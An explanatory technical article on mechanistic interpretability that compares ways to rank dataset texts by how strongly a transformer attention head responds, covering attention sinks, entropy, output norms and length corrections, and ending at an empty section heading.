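# Finding the texts that most strongly activate an attention head

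## What it means for an attention head to respond strongly to a text

Mechanistic interpretability studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, aiming to turn their weights back into algorithms that a person can follow. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, is the model's running state at that point in the text. Each layer adds to these vectors, and after the last layer the model uses each token's vector to predict the next token. The additions come from neurons in the MLP layers, which work on one token at a time, and from attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

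To learn what a neuron does, researchers often start by running the model over a large dataset, recording the neuron's activation at every token, and reading the texts where it is highest. If the top twenty snippets are all German legal prose, a decent first guess is that the neuron responds to German legal prose. This method takes little effort and requires no prior idea of what the neuron is for. It would be useful for attention heads too, but a head has no single activation to sort by, so researchers must first decide what counts as a strong response.

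### Why a neuron's texts sort themselves

A neuron computes the dot product of the running state at a token with a fixed input vector, then applies a fixed non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the running state. Only the activation varies from text to text, so ranking texts by activation ranks them by how much of the output vector the neuron added, which is its whole effect.

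For *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the language model OLMo-7B over 45,734 texts, slightly more than 20 million tokens, and kept the top 16 examples per list. A text could appear only once in a list, however many of its tokens scored high. A LessWrong post, *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, describes running 4 million snippets through Meta's Llama 3 8B and keeping the top 32 for each of the model's 458,752 neurons.

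Even for neurons, a single number can leave out useful information. Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two factors that can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze looked at a neuron in OLMo's final layer whose output vector raises the score of the word "again". They saw no obvious pattern in the top texts where both factors were positive. Where both were negative, which also makes the product positive, the top texts had many places where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". A list of the largest positive activations would have contained only texts of the first kind, so the signs of the factors can matter as well as the size of their product. But the neuron still writes along one fixed line, so texts can still be sorted by its activation.

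### What a head computes

An attention head determines which positions in the text to attend to and what information to bring back from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes the arithmetic in a form that separates these two functions.

The head first computes attention weights. It forms a query vector, W_Q xᵢ, from the running state xᵢ at a token, and a key vector, W_K xⱼ, from the state xⱼ at each token it can attend to. Both matrices are fixed once training ends. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well the two tokens match. The softmax function exponentiates these match scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give the attention weights. Implementations also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax, which the notation here leaves out. The weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that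 token i, the query token, gives to token j, the key token. The weights for each query token sum to 1. In GPT-type language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the full grid of weights on a text, called the attention pattern, is a triangle.

Next comes the fetching. Each key token has a value vector, W_V xⱼ. The head adds up these value vectors in proportion to the attention weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the size of the running state. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, one can just as well apply W_O to each value vector first and add up afterwards:

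hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ uⱼ, where uⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ

Here hᵢ is the head output at query token i, the vector that the head adds to the running state. The transformed value vector uⱼ is what key token j would contribute if it received all of the attention.

"Responds strongly" could mean that a head attends heavily to a token or that it writes a lot. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to move information from is completely separable from the choice of what information to move. The queries and keys set the weights A, and the value and output matrices set the vectors u. A head can therefore attend heavily to a token but write almost nothing because that token's u is short, or give a token a small weight but write a lot because its u is long.

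The amount of output is also a problem. On a text of 1,024 tokens, a neuron produces 1,024 numbers, while a head produces 524,800 attention weights and 1,024 output vectors. These vectors don't reduce to single numbers as a neuron's outputs do. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, an interactive tool from Anthropic for looking at attention heads, point out that a neuron's output has a single direction, while a head's output can use many and carry unrelated behaviours in different ones. In the models Elhage and colleagues consider, a head works in 64 or 128 dimensions, so two head outputs of equal length may be unrelated.

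A single coordinate of the value vector, say the seventeenth entry, can't serve as the head's activation. Rotating the whole space of value vectors and undoing the rotation in the output matrix would change that entry but leave the model computing exactly the same thing. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that coordinates have a meaning of their own only where something non-linear acts on each of them separately. This happens to neurons but not to queries, keys or values. A head's activation therefore has to be some summary computed from the weights and vectors, and there are many summaries to choose from.

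### Attention that lands on nothing

The largest attention weight is an unreliable summary of how strongly a head responds to a text, though it is the most natural one. The weights at each query token must sum to 1, so even when nothing in the text matches the head's queries, the attention has to go somewhere. In practice, it most often goes to the first token, whatever that token is.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found them in GPT-style models of every size it examined, including small ones, and on many kinds of input. It also tested the explanation that sinks arise because attention weights must sum to 1. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when softmax was replaced with an operation that doesn't normalise. The abstract claims only that normalisation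 is at least part of the cause, which seems justified by the evidence.

A sink usually has a small value vector, so attention to it adds little to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed heads that use certain tokens as a "default or resting position" when nothing in the text matches. For example, induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. When there is no earlier occurrence, they attend to the first token and write almost nothing.

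*One Token Is Enough* (2026), on a different family of language models, spells out why this amounts to doing nothing. By the triangle inequality a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

‖hᵢ‖ ≤ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖uⱼ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. (That work states the inequality for value vectors before the output matrix; it holds after it as well.) If most of the weight falls on a token whose vector is close to zero, the right-hand side is small unless some other token's vector is very long, and the head output must be at least as small. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) draws a neat consequence. Treat the first token's value vector as exactly zero, and the head output becomes the output that the other tokens would have produced among themselves, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. With 0.94 of the attention on the first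 token, the head runs at 6% of its volume.

So a researcher who ranks texts by the largest attention weight will mostly collect texts on which the head is idle. The usual remedy, ignoring the first token, is a rule of thumb. *Surgery* (2026), which uses sinks to study fine-tuning, defines a sink by the attention it receives and notes that a sink could therefore be anywhere in the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* found that several initial tokens acted as sinks in the models it studied. Keeping four of them restored the models' performance on long streams, but keeping one or two did not fully restore it. Heads also differ in how much they attend to the sink. In Llama 3 8B, *Surgery* shows one head in the last layer that attends heavily to it and one in the first layer that hardly does.

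A sink can also be useful to the model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that, in models that handle several media at once, the sink's small contribution acts as a shared bias, adding a similar shift at every token. Turning the head outputs at other positions towards the direction of this bias improved performance. This is a reason to consider sinks when explaining a model, but it matters less for ranking texts, because a shift that is much the same everywhere does little to distinguish one text from another.

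### Nanda's problem 6.28

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, built Neuroscope, a website that shows the top texts for neurons in a range of models. Problem 6.28 in his "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" is to find good ways to get "the equivalent of max activating dataset examples for attention heads". He added five ideas, each a short phrase. The formulas below are one way to make them exact for a single query token i.

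| Candidate | Score at query token i |
|---|---|
| Output norm | ‖hᵢ‖ = ‖Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ uⱼ‖ |
| Attention entropy | −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ |
| Largest attention weight outside the first token | max Aᵢⱼ over all j except the first token |
| Value norm, weighted by attention | Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖uⱼ‖ |
| Largest weight, or entropy, after value weighting | max over j of Aᵢⱼ ‖uⱼ‖, or −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ |

Entropy measures how spread out the attention is. It is 0 when one token receives all the attention and highest when all tokens receive equal amounts. Its unit here is the nat, which means that the formula uses the natural logarithm.

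Value weighting multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the key token supplies. Elhage and colleagues used it in their diagrams to show "how big a vector is moved from each position", and they recommend it because it makes resting positions less visible. They measured the value vector before the output matrix, and Nanda's references to the value vector most naturally mean the same. The formulas above use uⱼ, the transformed vector after the output matrix, because that is what reaches the running state. The products Aᵢⱼ ‖uⱼ‖ no longer sum to 1, so we divide each by their total to get pᵢⱼ before computing an entropy.

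Nanda's wording for the fourth idea, the maximum norm of the value "weighted by attention", is ambiguous in a way that matters. It could mean the sum in the table, or it could mean the largest single product, which would make it the same as half of the fifth idea.

Attention entropy and the largest non-first weight depend only on the attention weights. The value-weighted scores also take the value vectors into account, and the output norm measures the size of the head's final output. None of the five scores measures whether that output changed the model's prediction or distinguishes between the different things one head may write.

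No candidate is obviously correct, and the same is true for the opposite question of when a head is doing nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes 13 score functions for different ways a head can be inactive.

Nanda proposed choosing between candidate rules by testing them on heads whose behaviour is already understood. He would start with induction heads, then move to the indirect object identification circuit, a group of heads that predicts the name of a recipient. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave some milk to somebody, the circuit favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. *Tooling and Automation*, an online index of the same problems, lists the same tests in the same order. Nanda applies this reasoning to interpretability methods generally, checking which techniques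 would have found circuits that people already understand. If a rule is good, an induction head's top texts should be visibly full of repetition, without the researcher having looked for it.

### From scores to a ranked list

Such a rule scores each query token, or each pair of a query token and a key token. Turning these scores into a list of texts takes several more decisions.

The mechanical part is simple. One runs the model over the dataset, computes every head's scores, reduces the scores on each text to one number, and keeps the k texts with the highest numbers. Not everything has to be stored; the run on Llama 3 8B saved only the position of each top-scoring snippet in the dataset and looked the text up afterwards. Storing less is almost unavoidable for attention heads, because each head has half a million weights on a text of a thousand tokens. Anthropic advises, in the code its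 *headvis* repository offers to other researchers, storing only the largest weights in each row of the attention pattern, or those above a threshold.

The repository's score for a text is the largest attention weight in the pattern outside the first column and first row. The first column holds the attention that goes to the first token, the usual sink. The first row holds the attention that the first token gives, which is always 1 because that token can attend only to itself. If that row were included, every text in the dataset would tie for first place. HeadVis, which is built on this code, sorts its example texts by attention, but for the tool's plots of a head's internal vectors, Luger and colleagues pick a sample of token pairs by output norm.

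A text's score is usually the maximum or the mean of its tokens' scores. Take two texts of 100 tokens each, and score each token by output norm, the length of the vector the head writes there. In the first text, the norm is 5 at one token and 0.1 at the other 99. In the second, it is 1 at every token. The first text has the higher maximum, 5 to 1, but the second has the higher mean, 1 to about 0.15. If the head does something rare and specific, such as completing a name, the first text is the more useful one to read, and the mean would rank it too low. If the head responds to a general condition, such as the text being computer code, the mean will find long stretches of code, while the maximum may select a text because of a single odd token.

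The mean also depends on where the snippet starts and stops. If the first text is cut to the five tokens around its peak, its mean rises to 1.08, which is higher than the second text's. The maximum instead favors longer texts, because they give the head more chances at a high score. Using snippets of equal length reduces both problems. The run on Llama 3 8B avoided them by ranking 128-token snippets only by the activation at the 96th token.

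For an attention head, pair scores must be combined over key tokens before they are combined over query tokens. The mean over key tokens is useless for raw attention weights, because the weights sum to 1 and so their mean is always 1/n when there are n tokens to attend to. If the first token, which serves as the attention sink, is excluded, the mean becomes the total attention on the remaining tokens divided by their number. This gives some indication of whether the head is active, but not of which token it found. Rules based on attention therefore use a maximum or an entropy over the key tokens, even where a mean over the query tokens would be reasonable.

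The list of top texts can also contain duplicates. A passage that scores high may do so at a dozen neighbouring tokens, so GLUScope includes each text only once. This doesn't remove copies in separate documents, and in web data the same licence notice or cookie banner turns up in thousands of them, so sixteen entries on the list could amount to a single example. Removing near-duplicates, for instance by dropping any text that shares a long run of tokens around the peak with a text already on the list, takes little work and can change the list considerably. Nanda lists finding more diverse examples as a separate problem, the next one in his list.

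### Three texts under six scores

A small example shows how much the rules' results can differ. It uses three texts of four tokens each, with only the last token of each text as the query token. The vectors have two dimensions so that readers can check the sums by hand.

| Text | Attention weights on tokens 1 to 4 | Transformed value vectors of tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | (0.1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) |
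| B | 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | (0.1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (0.1, 0), (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 4) |

On text A the head is inactive because nearly all of its attention is on the first token, whose vector is short. On text B it attends mainly to one token, whose vector is sizeable. On text C it attends equally to every token, and two of the tokens have long vectors pointing in opposite directions.

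The head output on text C is the sum of the four vectors, each multiplied by a quarter. Its first coordinate is 0.025 + 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.025 and its second is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so its norm is 1.00. Adding the lengths of the four contributions instead, which prevents cancellation, gives 0.025 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1, or about 4.03. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Score | Text A | Text B | Text C | Highest |
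|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight outside the first token | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.25 | B |
| Attention entropy (nats) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.39 | C |
| Output norm | 0.10 | 1.66 | 1.00 | B |
| Largest value-weighted attention | 0.09 | 1.60 | 1.50 | B |
| Sum of value-weighted attention | 0.15 | 1.71 | 4.03 | C |
| Entropy after value weighting (nats) | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.11 | C |

Text B ranks first under three of the scores, and text C ranks first under three. Text A ranks first under none, but only because the table omits the simplest rule, which is to rank texts by their largest attention weight with the first token included. Under that rule, text A would rank first with 0.94, even though the head writes almost nothing on it.

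Ranking by entropy puts text B, where the head has found something, second in either direction. Maximum entropy, which Nanda listed, selects text C, where the attention has no focus. Minimum entropy favors focused attention, but it selects text A, where the focus is on the sink. Value weighting fixes the minimum-entropy ranking by giving text B the lowest entropy. It doesn't fix the maximum-entropy ranking, because text A, where the head is idle, scores almost as high as text C. Dividing by the total discards the information that the total was very small on text A.

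The two readings of Nanda's fourth idea also rank the texts differently. Text C is far ahead on the sum of value-weighted attention, but B leads on the largest single product, by 1.60 to 1.50. Lengthening C's two opposing vectors from 6 to 6.5 would be enough to put C ahead on both, because its largest product would rise to about 1.63. The output norm on C would stay at 1.00, because the two vectors cancel at any length.

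Whether to count the cancelled vectors depends on what one wants to know. Later layers receive only the sum, so the two long vectors on text C have practically no effect on them. But those vectors are most of the evidence for which tokens the head draws on in that text.

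## Ranking texts by where the head attends

Scoring a head by its attention weights alone requires no gradients or second run, because the model already computes the weights on every run. However, fast implementations of attention don't store the full grid of weights, so a researcher may have to switch to a slower one. The scores are also easy to interpret, because each large weight belongs to one query token and one key token, and a person can read both. Even a researcher who ranks texts another way, such as by output norm, will still look at the attention pattern of each top text to see where the output came from.

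The pairs are only useful if a reader can make sense of them, which is possible for at least some heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, a Google language model whose tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It tested how well each of BERT's 144 heads identified grammatical relations without further training, taking the other word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. Given a direct object, one head found the verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Another head matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed position. These are the best heads for each relation, and for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head hardly beat the best fixed position (70.4% against 70.2%).

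Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did almost exactly what Nanda later asked for. They ran GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and sorted the sentences for each head by the largest attention weight between any two tokens, so they could find a head's pattern without suspecting it beforehand. The top sentences for one head in a late layer contained a full name followed by its acronym in brackets. The head attended from the acronym to the part of the name that would supply the acronym's next piece. Another head attended from commas to the place name just before, as in "Amman, Jordan".

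### The largest weight outside the first token

Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of attention on average and over 97% in some heads. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this token is special partly because it attends only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same fixed calculation to it whatever text follows. Periods and newlines can become sinks in a similar way, because several heads treat them as if nothing came before them. A rule that excludes only the first token will still count attention to these sinks.

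Sinks can also appear far into a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, looked for such sinks in 11 model families and found them mainly in Qwen models and close relatives. In one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of a long reasoning text behaved normally up to layer 22, then became sinks. These sinks last 2 to 22 layers and usually fall on tokens that carry little meaning. A token can therefore be an ordinary key token for one head and a sink for another a few layers later, so no fixed list of positions can identify these sinks.

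Excluding all punctuation and newlines as key tokens throws away real examples. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* points out that punctuation tokens often gather information from the words before them. In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues show a head that handles rhyme and attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream", an example that excluding newlines would hide. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of BERT research, objects more generally that if attention to special tokens affects what the model does, conclusions drawn after deleting that attention aren't warranted.

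A better filter uses the token's state. Wong and colleagues compared each token's running state with the first token's at the same layer, and counted the token as a sink if the cosine similarity was above 0.95. A researcher could drop key tokens that meet this threshold and keep all other newlines. The test depends on the first token being a sink itself, which is less certain in newer designs. Some models have a learned sink parameter, an extra slot that can absorb attention without any token receiving it. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still draw substantial attention despite this slot, so a researcher would need to exclude both. Low attention to the first token also doesn't show that a model uses the rest of its context evenly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026)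 compared two models and found that the one with less attention on its first token relied more heavily on the end of the context.

Even with every sink removed, ranking texts by largest weight doesn't help with a head that always attends strongly. One GPT-2 head in Vig and Belinkov's study attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, so its largest weight will be close to 1 nearly everywhere, and tiny differences will decide which texts come first. In their corpus, 42% of neighbouring tokens stand in a direct grammatical relation, so this head matched grammar better than any other in the model, and a reader of its top twenty texts might well mistake it for a grammar head. Reading a few random texts alongside the top ones would expose the mistake.

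Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used a similar score to compare heads in translation models instead of texts. They took a head's largest weight at each token, leaving out attention to the end-of-sentence symbol, and averaged it over many sentences to get the head's "confidence". They also estimated how much each head contributed to the model's predictions by tracing predictions back through the network. The two measures mostly agreed, with one clear exception: the most important head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in a sentence, had low confidence. Low confidence isn't a problem when ranking texts for that head alone, because only their order matters. But a researcher who stores only weights above, say, 0.5 to save disk space might keep hardly any examples for that head.

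### Entropy in either direction

For a head that searches for something specific, such as the acronym head, the useful texts are those with minimum entropy, not the maximum entropy listed in Nanda's problem 6.28. But some heads normally spread their attention widely. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their output was roughly a blend of the whole sentence. In BERT's last layer, attention from the marker that opens the text had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. BERT uses that marker's vector to judge whether two passages belong together, so it makes sense for the marker to gather information widely.

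Ranking texts by minimum entropy selects for attention sinks, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues treat low average entropy as a sign that a head may be inactive. They accept that very diffuse attention can also mean inactivity, but they left that case out because heads in early layers often attend diffusely and early layers tend to be important. Entropy alone therefore doesn't establish whether a head is active.

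Vig and Belinkov partially fixed this by removing the attention to the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 before computing entropy. They also skipped any query token that gave the first token more than 90% of its attention. The three texts in the earlier example show why both steps are necessary. On text A, where the head is idle, the three remaining weights are 0.02 each. Rescaling makes them a third each, with an entropy of 1.10 nats, the same as on text C, so texts A and C would tie for first in a ranking by maximum entropy. The 90% rule removes text A, whose first token has 0.94 of the attention. Minimum entropy then selects text B, at 0.43 nats, where most of the remaining attention is on one token.

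With this filter, low entropy can help identify recognisable behaviour. The GPT-2 head with the greatest average attention distance, 14.2 tokens, also had one of the lowest average entropies, 0.41 nats, and attended to individual words in repeated phrases.

At that end of the scale, entropy and the largest weight are nearly equivalent measures. If the largest weight is m, the entropy can't be lower than −ln m, so an entropy of 0.41 guarantees a largest weight of at least 0.66. The two rules differ more when attention is divided. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens, the largest weight is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If it instead gives half to one token and spreads the other half evenly over 500 others, the largest weight is still 0.5, but the entropy rises to 3.80. Minimum entropy is therefore preferable for a head that attends to two or three tokens at once.

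### Correcting for text length

Entropy and the largest attention weight both depend on the number of tokens a head can attend to. Attention spread evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n and has an entropy of ln n. In a GPT-type model, n also grows within a single text, since the tenth token can attend to ten tokens and the thousandth to a thousand. Ranking by highest entropy therefore tends to select late tokens in long texts, while ranking by lowest entropy or largest weight tends to select early ones.

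Removing the first token makes the problem worse at the start of the text. The second token can then attend only to itself, so its entropy after rescaling is exactly 0. Each text therefore gets a perfect score under minimum entropy, unless the 90% rule skips this token. The simplest precaution is to leave out the first few dozen query tokens.

The table compares a query token that can attend to 10 tokens with one that can attend to 1,000. The third row shows the case where one token's match score, before the softmax, is 5 higher than every other token's.

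| Quantity | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight under even attention | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Entropy under even attention (nats) | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Weight on the one good match | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| That weight divided by 1/n | 9.4 | 129 |
| Entropy when two tokens get half each (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| That entropy divided by ln n | 0.30 | 0.10 |

An equally good match can get a weight of 0.94 in a context of 10 tokens but 0.13 in a context of 1,000, because the softmax also gives some attention to every poor match. Dividing the weight by 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the context, expresses it as a multiple of even attention. Clark and colleagues used this comparison when they noted that BERT's separator token, which occurs twice in a text of about 128 tokens, would receive around 1/64 of the attention by default. It received more than half in layers 6 to 10. However, ranking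 texts by this multiple overcorrects for context length. A token that receives all the attention in a context of 10 tokens scores 10, while one that receives a tenth of the attention in a context of 1,000 scores 100.

Multiplying the odds, A/(1 − A), by n − 1 would give about 148 in both columns. This is exact only because the example assumes that all the other tokens match equally badly, which is not true when there is an attention sink.

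Dividing entropy by ln n, where n is the number of tokens the head can attend to, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This suits a head that spreads its attention over all available tokens. For a head that always attends to two tokens, raw entropy is already comparable across positions, and dividing by ln n makes the same behaviour look more focused later in the text. The right correction therefore depends on what the head does, which the researcher is still trying to find out.

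Fixed-length windows remove the need to choose a formula, but n still varies within each window unless one compares only tokens at the same position. A window also excludes any match that lies before its start, and its first token is an arbitrary one that is likely to become an attention sink. I would still start with fixed-length windows, because the distortion is easy to see and a longer window reduces it.

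Averages over query tokens need similar care. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measures the attention a token receives by adding it up over the text and dividing by the text's length. This works in BERT, where every token can attend to every other. In a GPT-type model, only a token itself and those after it can attend to it. If 100 of 1,000 query tokens can attend to a token, and each puts half of its attention on that token, the token would score 0.05. Wong and colleagues divide by the number of query tokens that can attend to the token, which gives 0.5.

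### Grouping patterns by their shape

Scoring each text with a single number loses the shape of the attention pattern. Some researchers have tried to keep it by treating the grid of weights as an image. Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 of BERT's attention patterns by hand, sorting them into five classes such as vertical stripes (many tokens attending to the same one) and diagonals (tokens attending to their neighbours). They then trained an image classifier to sort patterns into these classes, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86. Patterns in the class most likely to reflect language structure made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task.

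Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, grouped attention patterns without hand-made classes. They collected 72 million patterns from three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code models, run on Java files cut to exactly 256 tokens. They treated each pattern as an image, hid half of it, and trained a vision model to fill in the missing parts, which forces the model to learn what attention patterns usually look like. They had to take logarithms of the attention weights first, because otherwise a few tokens with very large weights dominated and corrupted the reconstructions. They then grouped each head's patterns separately, about 110,000 per head, using the vision model's summary of each one.

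The groups included familiar diagonals and stripes, and nested squares that the team had not seen described before. The squares didn't appear when the input was random tokens, which suggests that they reflect something in the code. To test whether the groups carried information, Katzy and colleagues used them to predict whether the model's next token would be correct. The model was correct in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The predictions were right 55% to 60% of the time on several tasks, and the best result was just over 70%, for line endings in the largest model. Switching off a few of the heads that mattered most to these predictions produced up to 271 more correct answers out of 2,000, but switching off too many destroyed performance.

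That is modest evidence that a pattern's shape is related to what the model gets right. The grouping has a more practical use in collecting examples, since taking the top texts from each group would give a more varied list than taking them from the head as a whole. But similar squares at different scales ended up in separate groups, and the images contain no words, so someone still has to read the texts to learn what a group has in common.

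### Choosing pairs without measuring strength

The main objection to all these rules is that attention weights don't measure what the head moves. Clark and colleagues measured how much BERT's training loss would respond to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where tokens attend heavily to the separator token, small changes in that attention would affect the loss very little. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) reran the classifier of Kovaleva and colleagues after removing the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the head output. The share of vertical stripes fell, and the share of blocks, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, rose. Some of the most prominent features of the raw pattern therefore have no effect on the model.

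The objection rules out using attention weights to measure how strongly a head responds, but it has less force against using them to choose which token pairs to read. Once some other score has established that the head wrote something, attention can still show which token the head found. The pair won't always make sense, though. Luger and colleagues found a head that gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". Even when the pair does make sense, the head's purpose is still a guess. Vig and Belinkov suggested that the acronym head helps GPT-2 choose the next piece of the acronym. This is plausible, but checking it requires looking at what the head writes and whether this raises the score of the right piece.

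## Ranking texts by the size of what the head writes

A head affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the running state at each query token. If that vector is close to zero, later layers receive almost the same input as they would without the head, whatever its attention pattern. This is the best argument for ranking texts by output norm, and it holds wherever the attention sinks are. Output norm also covers a case that attention weights can't reveal. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a head can spread its attention over several ordinary tokens and still write almost nothing if those tokens all have value vectors near zero.

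Suppose a later neuron takes the dot product of the running state with a fixed vector r. The head changes the result by hᵢ · r, which is, in absolute value, at most ‖hᵢ‖ ‖r‖. If r has length 1, a head output of norm 0.1 can change the result by at most 0.1. But a large output may still have little effect, because it may point in a direction that no later component uses. Output norm is therefore more reliable for discarding texts than for ranking the rest.

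### Three sizes that are easy to confuse

By the triangle inequality, the output norm ‖hᵢ‖ can't exceed the sum of value-weighted attention. But it can be larger or smaller than the largest value-weighted attention, which is the length of the biggest single contribution. (Both value-weighted scores are taken here after the output matrix.)

In the earlier example, the two largest contributions on text C cancel, so the output norm is 1.00 although the largest contribution has norm 1.50. On text B, the output norm is 1.66 and the largest contribution has norm 1.60, because the other tokens add a little in the same direction.

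There is also a limit on how much can cancel. Call the largest contribution m and the sum of the lengths s. Even if all the other contributions pointed directly against the largest one, they could remove at most s − m from it, so

‖hᵢ‖ ≥ m − (s − m) = 2m − s

This guarantees an output norm of at least 1.49 for text B but nothing for text C, where the right-hand side is negative. When one token supplies most of what a head writes, the three sizes are close and the choice between them hardly matters. They diverge when the head draws on several tokens. Dividing the output norm by s gives a quick measure of the cancellation, which a researcher can store next to the score with almost no extra work. The ratio is 0.97 on text B and 0.25 on text C.

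The output can shrink even when the vectors don't oppose each other. Suppose a head attends equally to 100 tokens whose transformed value vectors all have length 1. If the vectors all point the same way, the output norm is 1. If they are all at right angles, it is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. In both cases the largest contribution has length 0.01 and the lengths of the contributions sum to 1, so neither score separates the two texts. For a head that averages over a whole text, the output norm largely measures how much the tokens have in common, which may be what the head detects, for instance that the whole passage is computer code.

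Later layers receive only the sum of the key tokens' contributions, so the norm of the head's output is the natural choice for ranking texts. The individual contributions can then show which key tokens are responsible for a large output.

### Before or after the output matrix

The output matrix W_O can stretch some directions of the value space and shrink others. If W_O triples the first axis and halves the second, the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1 before multiplication by W_O, but lengths 3 and 0.5 after it. The rest of the model receives the vectors only after this multiplication, so only the later lengths measure what reaches it.

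Norms measured before W_O is applied are also partly arbitrary. Stretching one axis of the value space tenfold in W_V and shrinking it tenfold in W_O would leave the model's output unchanged, but it would change the norms before W_O and could change the order of the texts. The norms after W_O would stay the same. Computing them need not take much compute either. If z is the weighted sum of value vectors, then ‖W_O z‖² = zᵀ(W_Oᵀ W_O)z, and the small square matrix W_Oᵀ W_O has to be computed only once per head.

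Sandoval-Segura and colleagues nevertheless measured outputs before W_O in their main experiments, which deleted heads with small outputs. They argued that W_O mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so two heads can cancel each other. Such cancellation does happen, but a norm computed for one head at a time misses it whether taken before or after W_O. They repeated the test with norms taken after W_O. While keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, they could delete an average of 8.60% of heads across three models using the earlier measurement and 8.29% using the later one. The later measurement did worse on two of the models and better on the third. The choice seems to matter little for finding idle heads, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would change the order of texts for one head.

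### Biases and normalisation

Some models, including GPT-2 and BERT, add a constant bias to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same fixed vector to the head's output on every text, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the fixed vector is (1, 0), and the rest of the output is (0.5, 0) on one text and (−0.8, 0) on another. Without the bias, the second text has the larger norm (0.8 against 0.5), but with the bias, the first does (1.5 against 0.2).

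Subtracting the head's average output over the dataset before taking the norm removes the bias and any roughly constant contribution from a sink. This works badly for a head that writes much the same vector nearly everywhere, because the outputs furthest from the average may be those where the head stops writing, and those texts would then rank highest.

The effect of a head's output also depends on the size of the running state, because later components read a normalised copy of that state. In Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model studied in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), each component first divides the running state by its root mean square, which is proportional to its norm. A head output of norm 5 can shift a state of norm 50 by a tenth of that norm, but a state of norm 500 by only a hundredth. Dividing the output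 norm by the norm of the running state at the same token accounts for this difference. Lieberum and colleagues found that changing one component usually had little effect on the final root mean square, because the last layers contribute most of it. They caution that treating the root mean square as fixed may fail when one deletes components in those last layers.

GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates. If a head adds the same number to every coordinate, this subtraction removes it before any later component reads the state. In a model with four coordinates, for example, a head output of (1, 1, 1, 1) would have a norm of 2 but no effect. Subtracting the mean from the head output before taking its norm leaves out the part that has no effect.

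### Vector norms in BERT

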